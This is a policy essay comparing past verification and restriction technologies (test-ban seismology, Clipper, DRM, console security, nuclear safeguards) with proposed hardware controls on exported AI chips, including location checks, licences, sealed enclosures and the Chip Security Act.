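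A more practical difficulty is that designers cannot test protection against future attackers. In an essay on what the 2001 result means, Barak imagines an addition function that "usually returns the sum" of two numbers. Many hours of ordinary use would show whether it is reliable enough. Testers would learn almost nothing about a security product from the same trial, because an attacker will look for the strange inputs that make it fail.

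Seismologists are closer to the person testing the addition function, because they try out their network on earthquakes, which do not attempt to evade it as a country does when it muffles a nuclear test in a cavity.

### The cost of a second violation

Hackers can also pass on their successes more cheaply than nuclear testers can. In his newsletter of May 2001, Schneier wrote that he could teach somebody to hot-wire a car, but that skills take time to teach. A class break needs no teaching, so the total cost of n violations changes as follows:

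- Each violation needs its own work: n × c
- One class break serves everybody: F + n × s

Here c is the cost of a separate violation, F is the cost of finding the break, and s is the small cost of using it. If a hacker spends $1 million on a break that a million people then use for free, the break costs $1 per person. The theory of muffling nuclear tests has been public since about 1960, but a country that wants to muffle a test must still dig a cavity.

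Copy protection also works better when breaking one device does not break them all. Rohlf (2024), who compares proposed controls on AI chips with DRM, argues that the cost of an attack should at best grow in proportion to the number of devices. The Xbox One comes close to that standard because an attacker has to work on each console's hardware separately. HDCP fell short because a single leaked key defeated it on every device.

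Detection systems can suffer class breaks too. The IAEA's practice of checking only declared sites was a weakness in the whole system, and any other country could have exploited it as Iraq did. Governments fixed it in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors more information and access in countries that accepted it. The test ban network loses power gradually because of the physics of seismic waves, and other kinds of detection may not behave the same way.

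### How often does each have to work?

Suppose a network has only a 30% chance of catching each hidden test, and a country needs five tests to develop a weapon. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

Now suppose that copy protection withstands 99.9% of skilled attackers, and 1,000 of them try. The chance that it survives them all is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

With 5,000 attackers the chance falls below 1%. These calculations treat every attempt as independent, which overstates the monitors' chances, because a cavity that hides the first test will probably hide the next. But detecting explosions is still easier than restricting computers. The National Research Council describes the essential task as putting potential violators "at risk of detection", which does not require catching every test.

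Detecting explosions was easier partly because a detector only has to report a test, not prevent it. The monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests but prevented none of them, so people would call it a failure if its task had been to stop them. Somebody has to act on what a detector finds, and in 2003 a correct report from the inspectors in Iraq did not prevent a war.

Monitors must also avoid false accusations, which requires more than a fair chance of being right. About 7,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year, so a network that mistook 1% of them for bomb tests would raise about 70 false alarms a year.

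Detection has an advantage in computer security too. Schneier argued in the same newsletter that hidden sensors and a rapid response would protect computer networks far better than barriers alone. Unlike a network owner, who can watch what an intruder does and respond, a film studio cannot watch what happens inside every customer's player.

### Physical or digital, detecting or restricting?

The three disputes mix up two contrasts. The test ban involved detecting a physical activity, while Clipper and DRM involved restricting a digital one. Clipper belongs with DRM even though the police wanted it for surveillance, because it worked only if the chip could stop users from encrypting without a valid LEAF. Other cases fill the empty cells:

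| | Physical activity | Digital activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Detecting violations** | Test ban network: worked for open tests. Nuclear safeguards in Iraq before 1991: failed. Biological weapons inspections: never tested | Copyright matching on video sites: catches plain copies, misses many disguised ones. Bans on modified consoles: worked for online play |
| **Restricting what people can do** | Locks on nuclear weapons: no publicly known defeat, but no known serious attack | Clipper: failed. Most copy protection: failed as a way to stop copying. Xbox One: held for twelve years |

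Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from exploding unless somebody enters a code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe. They have no known failures, which proves little about the locks themselves because armed guards also protected the weapons. No attacker is known to have spent months alone with a weapon, as hackers do with a game console. A government might also keep any failure secret.

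Automated copyright matching is more like seismic monitoring than DRM. YouTube's Content ID, introduced in 2007, compares uploaded videos with files copyright holders supplied. It runs on YouTube's own computers, so uploaders cannot switch it off, but they can flip the picture or change the speed until the match fails. The system also cannot judge whether a short clip is a lawful quotation, and it does not cover other websites.

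The difference between detecting and restricting explains the results better than the difference between physical and digital, but it doesn't explain every case. Iraq hid a large programme from detection for a decade, and the Xbox One also fits the explanation poorly. The difference between physical and digital does not explain the results, because Iraq's hidden programme was physical and Microsoft detected modified consoles entirely by digital means.

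Control over the place where the check happens is the best explanation. It accounts for the change in Iraq after 1991, Microsoft's bans and the forged LEAF. It also fits the nuclear locks, whose owners kept the weapons under guard. Biological weapons show that control is not enough without a recognisable trace, since an inspector could enter every laboratory and still not know what he was looking at. Class breaks and the need to succeed every time mainly explain why a failure does so much damage.

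Detection has a built-in advantage because a sensor can work anywhere the trace of a violation reaches, including places the violator cannot touch. A restriction usually has to be built into the device it restricts, and with DRM the attacker owns that device.

### Three cases chosen with hindsight

Test ban monitoring was the only success among the three cases, so anything unique to it will seem to explain why it worked. Besides the position of its sensors, it had generous government funding, decades to improve and only a few possible violators. Copy protection companies worked to product deadlines against millions of customers. Three cases are too few to show that the position of the sensors mattered more than these other differences.

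Comparisons give better evidence when fewer other things differ between the two sides. Iraq before and after 1991 was the same country with the same weapons programme, and the Xbox 360's internal checks and Microsoft's servers faced the same modified consoles. But somebody still picked these examples after learning how they ended.

The lesson also depends on when people draw it. Someone comparing these technologies in 1963 would have counted seismology among those that were not good enough. In 1990 they would probably have counted nuclear safeguards in Iraq as a success. In 1991 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites and that its reports had not indicated any significant diversion (Hansard, 1991). But a detector can find nothing either because nobody is cheating or because it misses everyone who is, so a clean record does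 not show that it works.

The choice of cases is also skewed toward failures, because people remember restrictions that somebody publicly defeated and have little reason to argue about those that work. Rohlf accepts that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's keys, has largely withstood attacks in recent years. But he adds that a government trying to escape export controls would invest far more than people who want to unlock iPhones. Phone owners also usually want the protection to work, whereas DVD player owners may want theirs to fail.

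## Do these precedents fit proposals to control AI chips?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get many of them in. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page for the bill of that name, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled in 2024.

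Some people therefore want to add hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or around an AI chip that report on its location or use, or restrict it. Three proposals show how much these can differ:

- Location checks by signal delay: trusted servers time how quickly a chip answers a message, which limits how far away it can be.
- Operating licences: a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a digitally signed permission.
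- Tamper-evident enclosures: chips sit in sealed boxes, and inspectors visit to see whether anybody has opened them.

### Who cites which precedent?

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) opposes controls that could disable a chip remotely. It presents the Clipper chip as proof that such controls are dangerous, because researchers found flaws in it that malicious people could exploit. This account is imprecise. The flaw Blaze found let users block police access but did not expose anyone's calls to strangers. The Athens wiretaps are a better precedent for what Nvidia fears, because the intruders switched on a function for copying calls that the manufacturer had built into the telephone exchanges.

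CSIS argues that Clipper damaged the reputation of American technology companies and gave European and Asian firms a chance to sell products without government access. It gives no figures for the losses, which would be hard to separate from the effect of American rules restricting exports of strong encryption in the same years.

The AI chip debate has also produced some evidence about trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which said that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the claim. So discussing such features in Washington was enough to cause trouble for an American product. But the Chinese government also wants its companies to buy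 Chinese chips, so its complaint is weak evidence of how a customer in Malaysia or France would react.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that location checks are nothing like Clipper. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives three reasons: a software update could add the checks to existing chips, the software could not read anybody's data, and companies would run the process in the open. The reason about data is the strongest, because Clipper existed to expose the content of calls, whereas a location check reveals roughly where a chip is. The reason about openness overstates the contrast, because the White House announced Clipper publicly and only the cipher was secret. The reason about software updates leaves out a drawback, since a check that needs no new hardware has to rely on whatever protection the chip already gives its keys.

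People who favour built-in controls usually prefer precedents in which the technology worked. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and others point to game consoles, phones and the seismometers that monitor the test ban. These are precedents for different things: consoles for restricting what the holder of a chip can do, and seismometers for reporting what happened. Success with one is therefore little evidence that the other would work.

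Nvidia rejects the comparison with phones. It argues that features such as "find my phone" are optional and under the user's control, while a hardware kill switch would be neither. That is a fair point about consent, but the technical problem is more similar than Nvidia allows, because a phone thief wants the tracking to fail just as a chip smuggler does. One difference is that a stolen phone's owner wants the tracking to work, while nobody near a smuggled chip does.

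### Where does the Chip Security Act stand?

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. His version required location checks within 180 days and told officials to study further mechanisms, possibly including ones that would slow a chip down, which the government could then have made compulsory. Later versions were looser. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a rewrite from that July, listed several acceptable methods:

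- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's premises
- regular certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- location checks by signal delay
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

By the end of August, an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) had changed the deadline to a year. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 also allows a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's central requirement: a mechanism that can reliably verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. This requirement describes what the mechanism must do but sets no threshold for how well it must work. Officials could meet it with a system that catches nine in ten smuggled chips, or one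 in ten if nothing better was practicable.

The bill may not forbid kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that it does. The passage the Fund quotes only rules out interpreting the bill as requiring any mechanism that might hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area).

Reports of the bill's progress conflict partly because it has moved both on its own and as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by a voice vote according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July,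 *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website, listed the bill among three chip bills that would go into a Senate amendment to the defence bill. But Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill, for unrelated reasons.

The latest reports suggest that the Chip Security Act is close to passing, but it is not yet law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico story that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, goes further, writing that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve their inclusion in the defence bill and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the bill's final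 text.

### Comparing the proposals feature by feature

Six features account for much of what happened in the older disputes. The three proposals differ on nearly all of them:

| | Location checks | Operating licences | Sealed enclosures with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it report or restrict? | Reports | Restricts | Reports |
| Who holds the chip? | The buyer, or a smuggler | The buyer, or a smuggler | A buyer who has agreed to inspections |
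| Which secret does it depend on? | Each chip's own identity key | The issuer's signing key, which works for every chip | Little or none |
| Can inspectors visit? | Sometimes, to follow up suspicions | It should work without visits | They must |
| How many devices? | Hundreds of thousands or more | The same | Fewer, if one enclosure holds many chips |
| How strong is the opponent? | Smuggling rings, perhaps with a government's help | The same, with unlimited time alone with the chip | A government or large company, with inspectors returning |
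| Closest precedent | Test ban sensors for the timing, HDCP for the keys | Game consoles | Nuclear safeguards |

Controls on AI chips would face a stronger opponent than most of those who attacked game consoles or DVDs. Microsoft wanted an attack on an Xbox One to cost about $600. On the estimate above, a smuggled AI chip is worth about $36,000 to $50,000, so a $600 attack would add less than 2% to the chip's cost.

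### Location checks by signal delay

A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature made with its own key. The server times the exchange. Because nothing travels faster than light, the time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 km away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. Real signals are slower because they travel through glass fibre along winding routes, so the checks give only a rough location.

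Satellite positioning would work less well than measuring signal delay, because satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and an attacker can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of methods from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also judged signal delay the most promising.

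The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The bill's supporters suggest about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

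Critics argue that the checks are easy to fool. CSIS lists virtual private networks, proxies and artificial delays, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that smugglers could route the signals through proxy networks. This objection is strong against any system that relies on a computer's internet address, but much weaker against timing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes officials using the delay in a chip's reply to rule out that it is farther away than its intended buyer. An artificial delay makes a chip look farther away, but the smuggler needs it to look closer. A proxy in Malaysia would have to forward the message to the chip in China and wait for the answer, which takes too long.

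The proxy could answer in time if it had the chip's key. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key, and an ordinary computer in Malaysia could then impersonate a chip in China. Researchers have published several attacks that recover such keys from the secure hardware in servers the attacker possesses. So a smuggler can't control the timing, just as a nuclear tester can't control the neighbours' seismometers, but does have the hardware that holds the key, as in HDCP.

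Giving each chip its own key helps because the smuggler then has to repeat the work for every chip, but at these prices that may be worthwhile. Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by fingerprints in the hardware instead of by keys, and in small tests their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Those tests measured whether the method can tell untampered chips apart. They didn't measure whether somebody could deliberately imitate a fingerprint, which is probably a harder question.

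A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The test ban is a poor comparison here because an explosion shakes the ground whether or not the tester wants it to. If seismometers detect nothing, any explosion must have been below a certain size. But a chip may send no signal for many innocent reasons. CSIS notes that the largest data centre operators rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons. The bill accepts audits or certification instead for unconnected data centres. Any other chip that sends no signal has to be referred to an inspector.

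CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommended roughly that system in September 2026, with centrally run signal-delay checks and physical inspections to follow up leads. One organisation would keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent body certified by the government would run the servers. CSET expected the system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a price that was "feasible but non-trivial". It also thought that the method's significant shortcomings had received too little attention. CSIS estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Inspectors would cost extra.

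Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip. A company in China can rent computing power from a data centre in Singapore without moving any chips. The test ban network can likewise detect an event without identifying it, although radioactive gas sometimes shows that the event was a nuclear explosion. To identify a chip's user, officials would need the data centre's customer records. The Commerce Department's rules on remote access, issued in November 2026, address this problem directly.

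### What does the industry mean by "infeasible"?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

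Both statements may be honest, because they can refer to different tasks. Writing software that answers a message and signs the reply is feasible, and the bill's supporters say that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Making the system reliable against a smuggler who can physically tamper with the chip is much harder, and nobody has tested that at scale. The supporters reasonably object that an industry that opposes deployment cannot cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. The 1996 committee on encryption faced the same problem and recommended that the government try key escrow on its own communications. CSET similarly proposes a period in which companies test different methods for chips before officials choose one.

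Checking the identity and location of AI chips is about to get a trial of sorts. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for these checks. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to confirm that the products are still there (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no starting date, and that its method of proving a chip's identity works only on its two newest generations of chips.

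The announcement also weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025, when it defended software features as optional and under the customer's control. The new software still cannot disable a chip, so it is not a kill switch, but these customers will have to accept it as a condition of buying.

### Operating licences

Licences solve the problem of chips that stop reporting. A regulator or manufacturer signs a licence that allows one chip to run at full speed for a limited period. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, it cannot receive a new licence and will slow down when the current one expires.

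The drawback is that control depends entirely on a check inside hardware that the opponent owns, as it did for console makers. Their experience suggests several ways the check could be defeated. Someone could work out the signing key, as happened with the PlayStation 3, or steal it, and then issue permissions for every chip. The start-up code could contain an error that no update can fix, as on the Nintendo Switch. Or someone could disturb the chip's power supply so that it skips the check, as on the Xbox One.

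The Xbox One is the strongest precedent for licences, since its protection lasted more than twelve years, but it overstates how well they would hold up on AI chips. Few people had much reason to break that console, while Chinese AI companies have a strong reason to run smuggled chips. They could also spread the cost of an attack over much more expensive hardware. A cluster of 10,000 chips at $40,000 each is worth $400 million. If finding a way past the licence check cost $10 million, and modifying each chip afterwards cost little, the break would add $1,000 per chip, or 2.5%. The Xbox One hack also requires hardware work that puts off ordinary console owners but would be routine for a workshop that handles thousands of servers.

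Microsoft had a second line of defence because it could use its servers to ban a console from online play. A training cluster, however, can run for months without any service from its manufacturer.

Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure applies most strongly to licences. An intruder who gained control of the licensing system, or a fault in it, could stop honest customers' chips from working. Nvidia says medical scanners and air traffic systems use its processors. Most of those machines would fall outside rules like the Chip Security Act, which covers only the most powerful data centre chips, but hospitals and airports also rely on data centres. Longer licences would make an outage less dangerous but would also give smuggled chips more time to run.

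### Should the standard be tamper evidence?

Some advocates of verification argued in 2026 that chip designers should try to make tampering detectable instead of trying to prevent it. Hardware that withstands a government laboratory may be impossible to make, and it is easier to make hardware that shows whether a laboratory has opened it. The IAEA already relies on this idea. Its inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material and on their own equipment, then return to check them. A government can cut any seal, but it cannot easily replace it with an identical one before the next visit.

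For AI chips, inspectors might record the unique surface pattern of a sealed enclosure and compare it at each visit. The operator would keep the chips and could break into the enclosure at any time, but would have to explain the damage. Inspectors would judge whether anyone had tampered with the enclosure, instead of relying on a circuit that the operator controls. This would also remove most of the need for a secret.

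Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips has secretly removed 5% of them, and inspectors choose 60 at random. The chance that they find at least one missing is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Inspectors have to choose what to check at random and arrive unannounced. Rehman objects that the bill refers only to "periodic" audits, which would give an operator time to move incriminating items, and contrasts this with nuclear inspections. An operator with missing chips could also use that time to borrow replacements.

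The most basic of the serious objections is that smugglers never agreed to be inspected. Seals suit an operator who wants to keep buying American chips, or a government that has signed an agreement, but they do nothing about an undeclared warehouse. Iraq ran its secret nuclear programme for a decade while inspectors checked only declared sites.

Inspectors also discover a broken seal only at their next visit. An operator could open an enclosure the day after one visit, copy the keys and train a forbidden model before the next. How much this delay matters depends on what the seal protects. A country that diverts nuclear material still has to build a bomb, which gives other governments some time to respond, but an operator can use copied keys immediately.

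Innocent damage would also be common, because technicians in data centres regularly replace failed parts. Inspectors could supervise repairs or accept a certain number of broken seals, but a cheat could imitate any excuse they accept. Nobody has yet tested enclosures for AI servers against a capable opponent who has months to practise on spare ones, so the claim that tamper evidence is easier than tamper resistance rests on nuclear practice and general reasoning. The claim is probably true, since the designer only has to make a perfect repair impossible, but even that may be hard.

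### Does AI shorten the time to compromise?

The times to compromise in the earlier table all describe human attackers, but AI systems now find software flaws too. In July 2026, as AI became better at breaking computer defences, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry are to share warnings and fixes.

Much of the time before a system was broken was not spent attacking it. Hackers needed only 16 days to exploit one error in the Xbox 360, while the flaw that Miceli found in the same console in 2025 had gone unnoticed for almost twenty years. Either that flaw was very hard to find or hardly anyone was looking. AI makes flaws easier to find and lets people with less skill look for them. Protection that depends on error-free software will therefore probably fail sooner than the old figures suggest.

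AI will not speed up physical work as much as the search for software flaws. Suppose that a break takes 35 months, the median for the seven systems, with 24 spent finding a flaw in software and 11 spent working on the hardware. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls to a little over 13 months. Even if the search were instant, the hardware work would still take 11 months. The split is invented, but it shows why AI should shorten the time a design stays secure by less if attackers must handle every chip than if a program can defeat it.

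Manufacturers can use the same AI systems to look for flaws before they sell a chip, and they have the design, which attackers usually lack. They could search start-up code as small as the Xbox One's very thoroughly. This helps new chips more than those already sold. The holder of a smuggled chip may also refuse updates, so a fix released after the sale may never reach the chips where it matters most.

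Cryptography used to be the part of these systems that designers could trust. The Clipper chip's cipher, Skipjack, survived while the access mechanism around it failed. Trust in cryptography has been weaker since 5 December 2026, when two leading AI developers published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption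 threat* (The Record, 2026).

The joint statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that AI chips use to prove their identity. If they did, and somebody could calculate a chip's private key from public information, a smuggler could fake the chip's answers without opening it. Every chip with the same kind of signature would be open to the same attack, much as every HDCP device was after the master key became public. The algorithm would be simple to change on the servers, but may be impossible to change in chips if the factory fixed their identity keys permanently.

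Seals and inspections are less vulnerable to this kind of progress, as long as they do not rely on electronic signatures. An AI system might help someone plan to forge a seal, but a person would still have to forge it by hand, on site, before the inspectors came back.
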